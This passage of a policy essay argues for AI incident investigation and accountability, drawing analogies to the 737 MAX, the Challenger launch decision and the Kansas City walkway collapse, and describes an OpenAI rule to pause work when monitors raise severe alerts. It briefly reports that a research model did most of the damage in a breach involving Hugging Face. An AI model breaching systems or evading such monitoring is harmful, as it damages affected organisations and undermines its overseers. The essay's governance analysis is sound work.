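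AI has no such body. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Subpoenas can bring out facts, but the threat of a lawsuit gives employees a good reason to say as little as possible. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, so the rule may not cover the research model that did most of the damage.

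Investigations so far have depended on what the companies would allow. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI. For an initial eight weeks, it lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would investigate accidents after they happened, so it would not need the missing tests that hold up a licensing system, but it also would not prevent the first accident of a new kind.

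### Personal accountability

Engineers can sometimes refuse an order because their own licence is at stake. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, the engineers responsible for the design lost their Missouri licences. But most American states don't require engineers who work for manufacturers to have a licence, so this protection is weakest in companies like Boeing, and AI developers have no equivalent.

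After an accident, the people with the most power often go unpunished. The only person US prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was a Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Fear of punishment also makes people hide mistakes. It makes more sense to hold senior managers responsible for the risks they accept, and to protect junior employees who stop a training run and turn out to be wrong.

OpenAI has introduced a rule that gives its staff some of this protection. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule requires someone to show that it is safe to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. If the June alert had counted as severe under this rule, the staff on call would have been expected to pause the evaluation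 without needing a manager's permission, unless they could show that the alarm was false.
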